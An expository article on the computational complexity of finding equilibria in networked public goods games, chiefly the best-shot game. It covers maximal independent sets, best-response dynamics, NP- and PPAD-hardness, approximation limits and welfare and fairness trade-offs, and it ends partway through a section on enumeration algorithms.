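# Computing equilibria in networked public goods games: hardness results and approximate methods

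## Public goods games on networks and four computational tasks

A public good is something that many people can use once somebody has paid for it, such as open-source software or clean air. In a public goods game on a network, each player decides whether to pay for such a good, and the benefit reaches only the player who pays and that player's neighbours. Economists use these games to study free riding, since every player wants the good but would prefer that a neighbour pay for it. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) began this line of work and showed that every network has an equilibrium in which some individuals contribute and others free-ride. In an equilibrium, no player wants to change their own decision while the others keep theirs. Computer scientists later asked how long it takes to compute an equilibrium, given a network and the players' payoffs. The answer depends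 a great deal on which equilibrium is sought and whether it is certain to exist.

### Players, links and payoffs

A network consists of n players and of links between pairs of them. Links run both ways here, except where the network is expressly a directed one. Each player chooses between two actions, 1 (contribute) and 0 (do not). Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, write the payoff in a general form. Let x be a player's own action, m the number of that player's neighbours who contribute, and c the cost of contributing. The player's utility is then

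U = g(x + m) − c·x,

where g is a function that never decreases: more contributions within reach are never worse. Both g and c may differ from player to player. What decides a player's choice is the extra benefit of one more contribution, g(m + 1) − g(m). If it exceeds c the player contributes, if it falls short the player does not, and if the two are equal either action will do.

Yu and colleagues have two applications in mind, crime reporting and vaccination. A person who reports a crime spends time and may run a risk, while the whole neighbourhood benefits from the lower crime rate. Parents who vaccinate a child bear the burden of doing so, and the public good is herd immunity. The shape of g depends on the setting. For example, an S-shaped g suits some models of file sharing between computers, and a convex g, under which each further participant adds more than the last, suits models of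 social unrest.

In the best-shot game, g jumps from 0 to 1 with the first contribution and stays there, and c lies between 0 and 1. A player's utility is

- 1 − c if the player contributes,
- 1 if the player does not but at least one neighbour does,
- 0 if neither the player nor any neighbour does.

A player's best action is therefore to contribute if no neighbour does and to abstain otherwise. The name comes from Hirshleifer, who described the game without a network in 1983. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, give the example of towns that must each decide whether to keep a library or a fire brigade. Two towns are linked if they are so close that one's brigade makes the other's unnecessary. They also describe a firm whose employees either drive to work or get a lift from a friend who does. Yu and colleagues rightly call the best-shot payoff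 a strong assumption, because it gives no benefit from a second contributing neighbour. This is roughly accurate for fire brigades but clearly wrong for herd immunity.

### Pure and mixed equilibria

A pure equilibrium is a choice of action for every player from which no single player gains by deviating. Take three players in a row, the middle one linked to both ends, and let c = 1/2. If nobody contributes, any player can gain 1/2 by contributing. If only one end contributes, the other end has no access to the good and can gain 1/2 by contributing. If the middle player and at least one end contribute, a contributor can gain 1/2 by stopping, because a neighbour already provides the good. These cases rule out six of the eight possible assignments. In the remaining two, which are equilibria, either the middle player contributes alone or both ends contribute and the middle player free-rides.

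The two equilibria differ in welfare, which Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), in *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, measure as the players' average utility. When only the middle player contributes, the utilities are 1, 1/2 and 1, and welfare is 0.833. When the two end players contribute, the utilities are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, and welfare is 0.667. The players cannot leave the worse equilibrium one at a time, because the middle player would have to give up 1/2 in utility to contribute a good that the end players already provide.

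On any network, the contributors in a pure equilibrium of the best-shot game form a maximal independent set, so everyone has access to the good. If k of the n players contribute and each pays the same cost c, welfare is 1 − ck/n, so the best equilibrium is the one with the fewest contributors.

Players may also choose at random. In a mixed equilibrium, each player contributes with a fixed probability, and nobody can raise their expected utility by changing their own probability. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the two actions; otherwise they would do better by always playing one of them. Suppose two players are linked and one contributes with probability q. The other gets 1 − c for certain by contributing and q on average by abstaining, so they are indifferent only when q = 1 − c. Both contributing with probability 1 − c is therefore a mixed equilibrium. When c = 1/2,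 both contribute a quarter of the time and neither does another quarter of the time, and each player's expected utility is 1/2. The average is 3/4 in either pure equilibrium, where only one player contributes.

This example contradicts Darvariu and colleagues, who justify their focus on pure equilibria by writing that the game has no mixed ones, citing Bramoullé and Kranton. The mistake probably comes from the version of the game in which players may contribute any amount. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) note in *Games Played on Networks* that many games with continuous actions have concave payoffs and no mixed equilibria. When returns strictly diminish, a player does better with one intermediate amount than with a gamble between a large and a small one, but a player who can only contribute or abstain has no intermediate amount to choose. The mistake does not affect the algorithms of Darvariu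 and colleagues, which search among pure equilibria.

The row of three players also has mixed equilibria. In one, at c = 1/2, the middle player contributes with probability 1/2 and each end player with probability 1 − √(1/2) (about 0.293). The second probability is irrational, so a computer cannot write out all its digits. Other mixed equilibria of this row use only rational probabilities, but some games with more than two players have no equilibrium that does. Computer scientists therefore usually look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some small ε by deviating.

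### The four tasks

"Computing an equilibrium" can thus mean any of four things:

1. find any pure equilibrium;
2. find the best pure equilibrium, usually the one with the highest welfare;
3. decide whether a pure equilibrium exists;
4. find a mixed equilibrium, or an approximate one.

For the best-shot game on a network with two-way links, most of these tasks are easy. A pure equilibrium always exists, so deciding existence is trivial, and Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, report a consensus in the literature that one is easy to find. A pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so finding one also solves the task of finding a mixed equilibrium.

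Finding the best equilibrium remains difficult. To test whether a profile (a list of everyone's actions) is an equilibrium, one need only look at each player and their neighbours, but checking whether another equilibrium has fewer contributors requires looking at the whole network. There may also be many candidates. Dall'Asta and colleagues examined a network of 20 players with four links each and counted 128 equilibria, of which two have four contributors and one has eight. At c = 1/2, welfare is 0.9 with four contributors and 0.8 with eight.

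Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists becomes a real problem once the payoffs change. Yu and colleagues construct a two-player game in which one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to do the opposite. One of them always wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium. They prove that deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete when payoffs may differ between players. Players need not differ for such problems to be hard. In *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, Gilboa and Nisan (2022) show that deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which anybody contributes is NP-complete where all players follow the same simple best-response pattern (a list of the best action for 0, 1, 2 and more contributing neighbours).

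Mixed equilibria are worth searching for when pure ones don't exist or are hard to find, which happens even in the best-shot game if links are directed. Papadimitriou and Peng give the example of clean air, which benefits the city downwind but not the city upwind. They prove that on directed networks, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete and finding a mixed one is PPAD-hard. Do Dinh and Hollender (2024) show in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* that finding an ε-approximate mixed equilibrium remains PPAD-hard for every ε small enough that the task is not trivial.

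### What the hardness terms mean

Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Checking whether a given profile is a pure equilibrium of the best-shot game is fast in this sense. It takes at most about n² steps for n players, because the algorithm looks at each player's links once. Trying every profile is not polynomial, since it takes 2ⁿ such checks, or about a million for 20 players and about 10³⁰ for 100.

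P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Whether a game has a pure equilibrium is a problem in NP, because the equilibrium itself is the evidence. Finding the best equilibrium is not in NP as stated, because it is not a yes-or-no problem and an equilibrium alone does not prove that no other is better. Theorists therefore ask whether there is an equilibrium with at most k contributors. Answering this quickly for every k would also quickly give the smallest possible number of contributors.

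A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast way to turn any instance of A into an instance of B, and to turn a solution of B back into a solution of A. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To prove that a new problem is hard, one therefore reduces a known hard problem to it, not the other way around.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. We can build a second network that links two people exactly when they are *not* friends. A group of mutual friends in the first network is then a group with no links in the second. This construction is a complete reduction, and it shows that finding a large set of unlinked players is at least as hard as finding a large set of mutual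 friends.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them (tens of thousands, by Fortnow's count), and P would equal NP. Most theorists believe that P does not equal NP, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it either way.

NP-completeness also does not imply that a problem takes something like 2ⁿ steps. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The exponential time hypothesis conjectures that satisfiability needs exponential time, but Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), mentions an algorithm that refutes it. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow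 points out that existing tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, and he treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

Mixed equilibria need a separate notion of hardness. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, so the remaining problem is to find one. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, sets out Nimrod Megiddo's argument that this search is almost certainly not as hard as satisfiability. Suppose a reduction turned every formula into a game, and every equilibrium of that game into a correct yes-or-no answer about whether the formula can be satisfied. If a formula cannot be satisfied, its game still has an equilibrium, which translates into "no". Anyone could check the equilibrium and repeat the translation, so the equilibrium would be short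 evidence that the formula cannot be satisfied. Short evidence of this kind would then exist for the no-answers of every problem in NP, which theorists think almost as unlikely as P = NP.

The class that does fit is PPAD, which is defined by a puzzle about a graph with 2ⁿ nodes, too many to list. A short program computes the next and previous nodes of any node, if it has them. One given node has a next node but no previous one, so a line starts there. The task is to find another node where a line starts or stops. Such a node must exist because the graph is finite and the line cannot revisit a node, since each node has at most one previous node and the first has none. But the line may pass through exponentially many nodes, and nobody knows a general shortcut to its end. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to this puzzle, and a problem is PPAD-hard if the puzzle reduces to it. In *The Complexity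 of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) describe their proof that finding a mixed equilibrium of a general game, to within a given ε, is exactly as hard as the puzzle.

If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. But PPAD-hard problems could have fast algorithms even if P and NP differ, and Goldberg concedes that this makes PPAD-hardness weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) cites some independent support for the hardness of PPAD, in the form of several results that derive it from cryptographic assumptions.

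## Finding any equilibrium of the best-shot game

When links run both ways, a computer can find a pure equilibrium of the best-shot game in little more time than it takes to read the list of links. The players can also reach one by switching to a better action whenever they have one, as long as they do not all switch at once.

### Equilibria as maximal independent sets

A set of players is independent if no two of them are linked. An independent set is maximal if every player outside it is linked to someone inside, so nobody else can join. The contributors in a pure equilibrium always form a maximal independent set, and every such set gives a pure equilibrium.

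Suppose first that a profile is an equilibrium. If two linked players both contributed, either could stop, keep access to the good through the other and save c. So no two contributors are linked. If a player neither contributed nor had a contributing neighbour, they would have utility 0 and could get 1 − c by contributing. So every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour, and the contributors form a maximal independent set.

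Now suppose exactly the members of a maximal independent set contribute. A member has no contributing neighbour, so stopping would lower its utility from 1 − c to 0. A player outside the set already has access to the good, so contributing would lower its utility from 1 to 1 − c. This is therefore an equilibrium. The proof uses only that c lies between 0 and 1, so the equilibria stay the same if c varies across players within that range.

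The correspondence between equilibria and maximal independent sets goes back to Bramoullé and Kranton, whose 2007 model lets players contribute any amount. A player's benefit depends on the total that the player and their neighbours provide, with diminishing returns, and each unit costs the same. Every player therefore wants the same total, say one unit, and provides whatever the neighbours don't. If the members of a maximal independent set provide one unit each and everyone else provides nothing, nobody wants to change. But this model also has equilibria in which players share the effort. Two linked players can split the unit in any proportion, and three mutually linked players can provide a third each. Maximal independent sets describe only the "specialised" equilibria, in which each player provides the whole unit or nothing. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (Dall'Asta,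 Pin and Ramezanpour, 2009) justifies the restriction to two actions by noting that only specialised equilibria are stable.

A maximal independent set is easy to build by going through the players in any order and adding each one unless a neighbour is already in the set. The result is independent by construction, and it is maximal because every player left out has a neighbour in the set. The procedure looks at each link at most twice. Any network with at least one link has more than one equilibrium, since either of two linked players can come first in the order and they cannot both belong to the same set.

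### Players who revise one at a time

In best-response dynamics, the players start from an arbitrary profile and revise their actions one at a time, each switching to the action that is best given the others' current actions.

This process must stop, because a player who starts contributing never has reason to change again. Players start only when none of their neighbours contributes. Those neighbours then have access to the good and no reason to start, so the new contributor never gets a contributing neighbour and never wants to stop. Each player can therefore switch at most twice, first from 1 to 0 and then back to 1, so n players make at most 2n switches in total. *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game* (Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues, 2016) likewise reports that the number of steps grows only linearly with the number of players.

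Some players switch twice. Suppose three players, A, B and C, are connected in a line and all contribute at first. A stops because B contributes, and then B stops because C contributes. A has now lost access to the good and starts contributing again, so the process ends with A and C contributing. If A and C had revised before B, both would have stopped, leaving B as the only contributor.

Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, measure time in "fair rounds", in which every player revises once, one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary. They prove that two rounds are enough from any starting profile. After the first round, no two linked players contribute, because whichever revised last would have seen the other contributing and chosen 0. In the second round, no contributor stops, because none has a contributing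 neighbour, and every player who still lacks access on their turn starts contributing. One round is not always enough. In the example above, if A, B and C revise in that order, A still lacks access when the round ends. But if nobody contributes at the start, nobody ever has to stop, and a single round works the same way as the list.

These bounds depend on there being only two actions. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies continuous effort. A player's best response is 1 − δS, or zero if that is negative, where S is the neighbours' total effort and δ (between 0 and 1) measures how well it replaces the player's own. When players revise in random order, their efforts generally approach an equilibrium without reaching it, and the approach can be arbitrarily slow. For example, two linked players both provide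 1/(1 + δ) in equilibrium, and if they take turns revising, each revision multiplies the remaining distance by δ. Cutting that distance to a tenth takes 22 revisions at δ = 0.9 and about 230 at δ = 0.99.

Misiak and Dziubiński identify another cause of delay on larger networks. A player who has long provided nothing may start contributing when everyone else has nearly settled, and the neighbours then have to adjust again. In the best-shot game, a late start doesn't make the neighbours adjust, because a player starts only when no neighbour is contributing.

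### Players who revise simultaneously

Convergence can fail if all players revise at once. Suppose two linked players both abstain. Each sees that the other does not contribute, so both start. Each then sees a contributing neighbour, so both stop, and the cycle repeats forever. The same happens on any network where every player has a neighbour and nobody contributes at first.

The two players can break the cycle by revising at random. If each revises with probability 1/2 in every period, there is an even chance that exactly one of them does, which puts them in equilibrium. This takes two periods on average. For larger networks, Dall'Asta and colleagues point to a randomised algorithm by Michael Luby that builds a maximal independent set in time proportional to log n, with all players working in parallel. In one version, each undecided player draws a random number and joins the set if its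 number is lower than those of all its undecided neighbours. The neighbours of the new members then drop out, and the remaining players draw again.

Players with unique names can find an equilibrium without random numbers. Hirvonen and colleagues report that if nobody has more than some fixed number of links, the fastest possible method takes about log* n rounds of messages between neighbours. Log* n is roughly the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is small. It grows without limit, but so slowly that it is only 5 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Two fair rounds, however, are enough for a network of any size. The two results are compatible because players in a fair round revise in sequence, so the effect of one revision can travel across the whole network before the round ends.

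### Potential functions

The argument that each player switches at most twice fails when a second contribution in a player's neighbourhood is still worth making, because several neighbours may then start contributing after the player has. Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-based search for efficient equilibria of the public goods game*, study a more general game in which players get additional utility when several neighbours contribute. They prove that best-response dynamics still converge by showing that this is a potential game.

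A potential function assigns a number to each profile. In the definition by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley (1996), which Bramoullé and Kranton use in their 2015 chapter, when one player switches actions, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's utility. Every switch that benefits the player who makes it therefore raises this number. No profile can recur, and since there are finitely many profiles, the switching must end. It ends at a profile where no player can gain by switching alone, which is a pure equilibrium.

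The best-shot game does not quite meet this definition. In the earlier example with A, B and C in a row, suppose that only C contributes at first. Then A starts contributing, B starts, A stops, and B stops. The changes in the moving player's utility are 1 − c, −c, c and c, which add up to 1. But all players are back to their original actions, so the changes in a potential function would have to add up to 0.

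For convergence, however, it is enough that the number rises whenever the player who switches gains. Best-shot is a potential game in this wider sense. The function that Bramoullé and Kranton give for games with threshold best responses reduces here to

φ = k/2 − L,

where k is the number of contributors and L the number of links between two contributors. A player who starts with no contributing neighbour raises φ by 1/2. A player who stops because m neighbours contribute removes m such links and raises φ by m − 1/2, which is at least 1/2.

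This extends to players who want more than one contribution. Suppose each further contribution is worth less than the last, so that player i wants to contribute only if fewer than tᵢ neighbours do. Let each contributor i add tᵢ − 1/2 to φ instead of 1/2. Then φ rises by at least 1/2 whenever player i starts contributing with fewer than tᵢ contributing neighbours, or stops with tᵢ or more. A pure equilibrium therefore exists for all such thresholds. The argument needs two-way links because each link between contributors must count equally for the players at both ends.

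This more general argument gives a weaker bound on the number of switches. Suppose 100 players are all linked to one another and all contribute. Then φ starts at −4,900 and ends at 1/2, and each switch raises it by at least 1/2, so the bound is 9,801 switches. The direct argument for the best-shot game gives a bound of 200, and the actual number is 99, because all but one of the players stop contributing.

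A potential function does not guarantee that the number of rounds stays fixed as the network grows, either. Hirvonen and colleagues compare the best-shot game with a "minority game", in which players want to do the opposite of what most of their neighbours do. Each improving switch in the minority game raises the number of links between players with different actions, so the process must end. Yet on some networks, when all players start with the same action, the number of fair rounds grows at least in proportion to log n.

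Komarovsky and colleagues suggest using the potential function to search for equilibria with particular social properties. The function φ above would be a poor guide to welfare because L is 0 in equilibrium, so φ is highest at the equilibrium with the most contributors, which is the worst one.

### How the order of revision affects welfare

Yu and colleagues credit Levit and colleagues with showing that best response finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, but warn that this equilibrium may not have the highest welfare. Komarovsky and colleagues show that every pure equilibrium meets a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other profile makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Free riders have the highest possible utility, 1. A contributor can gain only by stopping while some neighbour contributes instead, and that neighbour was a free rider and is worse off contributing.

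Finding an arbitrary equilibrium guarantees little about welfare, as a star network shows. The centre is linked to every other player, and there are no other links. In equilibrium, either the centre contributes alone or all n − 1 outer players contribute and the centre does not. Both equilibria are Pareto efficient, but with 100 players and c = 1/2, welfare is 0.995 when the centre contributes and 0.505 when the outer players do.

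On the star, best response in random order nearly always finds the worse equilibrium, in which all the outer players contribute. If nobody contributes at first, the centre contributes only if it revises before everyone else, which has probability 1/n. Otherwise an outer player contributes first, the centre free-rides, and all the other outer players have to contribute as well. Starting with everyone contributing does not help. If the players revise once each in random order, the centre keeps contributing only if it revises last, which also has probability 1/n.

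Best response can even make a good starting profile worse. Suppose the centre and one outer player contribute. If the centre revises first, it stops contributing, and the number of contributors rises from 2 to n − 1. In experiments on random games, Levit and colleagues found that best response alone settled on equilibria less efficient than the starting profile, while their method with side payments found more efficient ones.

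The choice of equilibrium matters less on a ring. There must be one or two free riders between successive contributors, because two contributors cannot be linked and the middle one of three free riders would have no access to the good. On a long ring, contributors therefore make up between one third and one half of the players. If nobody contributes at first and the players revise in random order, about 43% end up contributing.

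To derive this figure, let each player arrive at a random time t between 0 and 1 and contribute if neither neighbour already does. Let q(t) be the probability that the right-hand neighbour of a player who has not yet arrived is not contributing at time t. During a short interval dt, that neighbour starts contributing if they arrive (probability dt) and the next player along is not contributing (probability q(t)). So q falls at the rate q(t), which gives q(t) = e⁻ᵗ. On a very long ring, the left-hand neighbour behaves in the same way and independently, so a player who arrives at time t contributes with probability e⁻²ᵗ. Averaged over arrival times, this probability is (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 0.432.

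Brightwell, Janson and Luczak (2015), in *The greedy independent set in a random graph with given degrees*, give the same value for a long ring and credit it to the chemist Paul Flory, who calculated it in 1939. *Greedy maximal independent sets via local limits* (2019) traces chemists' interest in the process back to 1931. Chemists call it random sequential adsorption, in which particles land on a surface at random and block the sites next to them.

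In large random networks where everyone has d links, with d at least 3, filling in random order makes a share ½[1 − (d − 1)^(−2/(d − 2))] of the players contribute, a formula by Nicholas Wormald that Brightwell and colleagues confirm. The table compares this share with the smallest and largest shares that Dall'Asta and colleagues estimate for such networks using a method from statistical physics. Their upper estimates are less reliable because the equations become unstable there. The first row is the ring, where the smallest and largest shares are exact.

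| Links per player | Fewest contributors | Random order | Most contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 30.2% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 21.1% | 28.7% |

Random order thus produces about 30% more contributors than the best equilibrium on a ring, and about 66% more when everyone has ten links. At c = 1/2, this lowers welfare by only about 0.05 and 0.04, respectively, because most players free-ride anyway.

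Random order does not pick evenly among the equilibria, either. Higuita-Diaz, López and Roldán-Correa (2026), in *Random Sequential Adsorption versus the Uniform Ensemble of Jammed Configurations*, compare it with a uniform draw, in which every equilibrium is equally likely. On a long row of players, the uniform draw gives about 41.2% contributors, against 43.2% for random order. They prove that on every row and every ring, random order is at least as likely as the uniform draw to produce more than k contributors, for any k. This bias towards equilibria with more contributors, and so a higher total cost, also holds on all 31 connected networks with fewer than six players, but some networks with six or more show the opposite bias. Nobody has yet characterised the networks on which random order does worse than the uniform draw.

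Hirvonen and colleagues give a reason to expect quick local adjustment to miss the best and worst equilibria. For any d of at least 3, they construct networks with d links per player in which a share 1/(d + 1) of the players contribute in the best equilibrium and half contribute in the worst. Other networks have the same local structure around every player but no such extreme equilibria. A process that ends before information can cross the network cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it cannot reliably find the extremes where they exist. From a random start, best response leaves on average at most about 2 ln(d)/d of the players contributing. When each player has 100 links, this bound is about 9%, compared with 1% in the best equilibrium and 50% in the worst.

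Best response can reach any equilibrium if players revise in the right order. If nobody contributes initially and the members of a maximal independent set revise before everyone else, they all start contributing and nobody else does. But choosing that order requires already knowing the set, and trying every set is infeasible on large networks. Even a row of 100 players has about 1.6 trillion equilibria, by the counting formula that Higuita-Diaz and colleagues use.

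## Finding the best equilibrium of the best-shot game

A planner who can recommend actions but not enforce them has to recommend an equilibrium, since otherwise somebody would gain by ignoring the advice. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard. How much this matters depends on the size of the network and on whether the planner cares about the number of contributors or about welfare.

### Welfare and total cost

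Since everyone has access to the good in equilibrium, welfare depends only on what the contributors pay. If they pay C in total, the n utilities add up to n − C, and welfare is

W = 1 − C/n.

When everyone has the same cost c, the best equilibrium is the smallest maximal independent set. When costs differ, it is the maximal independent set with the lowest total cost, which may be larger. Suppose the centre of a star has cost 0.9 and its three outer players have cost 0.1 each. Welfare is 0.775 if the centre contributes and 0.925 if the three outer players do.

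A set of players is dominating if every player outside it has a neighbour inside it. Haraguchi (2018), citing a 1962 book by Claude Berge, notes in *An Efficient Local Search for the Minimum Independent Dominating Set Problem* that an independent set is maximal exactly when it is dominating. The best equilibrium therefore solves the minimum independent dominating set problem when costs are equal, and the weighted version when they are not.

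Requiring independence can reduce welfare. Suppose a network of 22 players has two linked hubs, each with ten other neighbours who have no other links. If both hubs contribute, everyone has access for a total cost of 2c, and no other profile has higher welfare. But this is not an equilibrium, because either hub could stop contributing and use the other's good, even though its own ten neighbours would lose access. In equilibrium at most one hub contributes. If one does, the other hub's ten neighbours must also contribute, for a total of 11 contributors. If neither does, all 20 outer players contribute. At c = 1/2, welfare is 0.955 when both hubs contribute, 0.75 in the two best equilibria and 0.545 in the worst.

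### Why the number of contributors is hard to approximate

When an optimum is hard to find, one can look for an algorithm that always comes within some factor of it. Magnús Halldórsson proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium with at most n^0.99 times the fewest possible contributors, and the same holds for any other exponent below 1. This rules out any useful factor, since every equilibrium has between 1 and n contributors and is therefore already within a factor of n of the optimum.

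*Approximating Highly Inapproximable Problems on Graphs of Bounded Twin-Width* (2022) sets out Halldórsson's reduction, which starts from a logical formula. The formula consists of clauses, each of which lists a few variables or their negations and holds if at least one of them does. The reduction turns it into a network as follows:

- Each variable becomes a trio of mutually linked players: a "true" player, a "false" player and a third player with no other links.
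- Each clause becomes a group of r players who are not linked to one another. All of them are linked to the "true" player of every variable in the clause, or to its "false" player if the clause negates the variable.

The third player in a trio can get the good only from within the trio, so exactly one member of each trio contributes in equilibrium. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the matching "true" and "false" players can contribute. Every player in a clause group then has a contributing neighbour, so there is only one contributor per variable. If no assignment satisfies the formula, at least one clause fails whichever trio members contribute. None of the r players in that clause's group has a contributing neighbour in the trios, so all r must contribute.

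With 10 variables, 40 clauses and r = 1,000, the network has 40,030 players. The best equilibrium has 10 contributors if the formula can be satisfied and at least 1,010 if it cannot. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the best would find at most 1,000 contributors in the first case, so we could tell from its answer whether the formula can be satisfied. Making r a higher power of the number of variables widens the gap until it is nearly proportional to n.

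The same paper shows that the result still holds on networks with a twin-width of at most 9. A network has low twin-width if one can shrink it to a single point by repeatedly merging players who have nearly the same neighbours. Unlike this problem, several others that are very hard to approximate in general become much easier on such networks.

*Time-Approximation Trade-offs for Inapproximable Problems* (2015) extends the hardness to algorithms that may take more than polynomial but less than exponential time. The extension relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is all Halldórsson's theorem needs.

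### Why welfare is easier to approximate

Halldórsson's theorem concerns the ratio between two numbers of contributors, but welfare depends on the share of players who contribute. That share is at most 1, so if all players have the same cost c, every equilibrium has welfare of at least 1 − c. The best possible welfare is below 1, so at c = 1/2 every equilibrium achieves at least half of it. With unequal costs, welfare is at least 1 minus the players' average cost.

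In the network of 40,030 players, the hundredfold difference in contributors hardly affects welfare. At c = 1/2, welfare is 0.9999 with 10 contributors and 0.987 with 1,010.

Still, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best welfare unless P = NP. This follows from a theorem by Johan Håstad. He proved that, for formulas with three variables per clause, it is NP-hard to distinguish those that can be satisfied from those in which every assignment fails nearly an eighth of the clauses or more. We can apply Halldórsson's reduction to these formulas, with r so large that the clause groups contain almost all players. If the formula can be satisfied, the best equilibrium has welfare close to 1. If it is of the second kind, at least about an eighth of the players must contribute, and welfare is at most about 1 − c/8. At c = 1/2, a fast algorithm thus cannot guarantee more than about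 94% of the best welfare.

### Fairness

Darvariu and colleagues also consider a planner who wants utilities to be equal. They define fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all ordered pairs of players, divided by 2n times the total utility. If everyone has the same utility, the coefficient is 0 and fairness is 1.

With equal costs, fairness depends only on the share x of players who contribute. There are nx contributors with utility 1 − c and n(1 − x) free riders with utility 1. A contributor and a free rider differ by c, and there are 2n²x(1 − x) ordered pairs of this kind. Total utility is n(1 − cx). The loss of fairness is therefore

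2n²x(1 − x)c / [2n · n(1 − cx)] = x(1 − x)c / (1 − cx).

This loss is largest at x = [1 − √(1 − c)]/c. For c = 1/2, the peak is at x = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, where fairness is 0.828. Below the peak, an equilibrium with fewer contributors is fairer and has higher welfare. Above it, most players already contribute, so adding contributors makes utilities more alike but lowers welfare.

The network with two hubs shows the conflict. At c = 1/2, fairness is 0.833 in the best equilibria, where half the players contribute, and 0.924 in the worst, where 20 of the 22 do. A planner who maximised fairness alone would move from one of the best equilibria to the worst, which saves one hub the cost of contributing but imposes it on ten other players.

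This conflict does not arise when costs are equal and every player has the same number of links, d. The k contributors have dk links, all to free riders, and the free riders have d(n − k) links in total, so k is at most n/2. This is below the peak for every c, so the equilibrium with the fewest contributors is also the fairest. When costs differ, fairness depends on which players contribute as well as how many.

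### How many equilibria there are

Dall'Asta and colleagues also examined a scale-free network of 20 players. In the regular network of the same size, which has 128 equilibria, every player has four links. Players in the scale-free network have four links on average, but a few have many and most have few. The table shows how many equilibria have each number of contributors, with welfare and fairness at c = 1/2.

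| Contributors | Equilibria, regular network | Equilibria, scale-free network | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| 6 | 58 | 6 | 0.850 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 42 | 5 | 0.825 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.775 | 0.840 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 0.725 | 0.829 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.829 |
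| Total | 128 | 48 | | |

On the regular network, all but three equilibria have five to seven contributors, so an arbitrary one is usually not far from the best. The scale-free network has fewer equilibria, but their numbers of contributors vary more. The most common number is ten, while the minimum is four. Dall'Asta and colleagues suggest making the players with many links contribute, but on a regular network every player has the same number of links. They also found that other networks of the same size, generated by the same random process, had completely different distributions.

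Large random networks are more predictable. In *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, Dall'Asta and colleagues estimate that a network of n players has about e^(n·s(x)) equilibria in which a share x of players contribute. The function s(x), called the entropy, rises from 0 at the lowest possible share to a single peak, then falls back to 0 at the highest. For networks with four links per player, solving their equations gives a peak of s = 0.2475 at a share of about 31%, which implies about 1.28ⁿ equilibria in total. For 20 players the formula gives 141, not far from the 128 in the table, and for 100 players it gives about 56 billion.

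The lowest possible share is about 22%, where the entropy is 0. The best equilibria are therefore an exponentially small fraction of all equilibria, so random draws will almost never find one on a large network.

However, other methods can find good equilibria on these networks. Dall'Asta and colleagues use belief propagation to estimate how likely each player is to contribute in an equilibrium with few contributors. They fix the action of the player whose estimate is most certain, then recompute the estimates for the rest and repeat. On networks of 10,000 players with four links each, this found equilibria in which 22.8% of players contribute, compared with an estimated minimum of 22.3%. With ten links each, it reached 13.4%, compared with 12.7%. At c = 1/2, these gaps reduce welfare by less than 0.004. Dall'Asta and colleagues consider the results still far from the theoretical limits,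 which is fair if the goal is the exact minimum.

### Enumeration and faster branching

An exact algorithm can list all equilibria and keep the best. To do this efficiently, it picks the undecided player with the fewest undecided neighbours, say d of them. That player or one of those neighbours must contribute, so there are d + 1 options. Each option settles at least d + 1 players: the new contributor and the neighbours who can now free-ride. The algorithm explores every option and repeats these steps on the remaining players.

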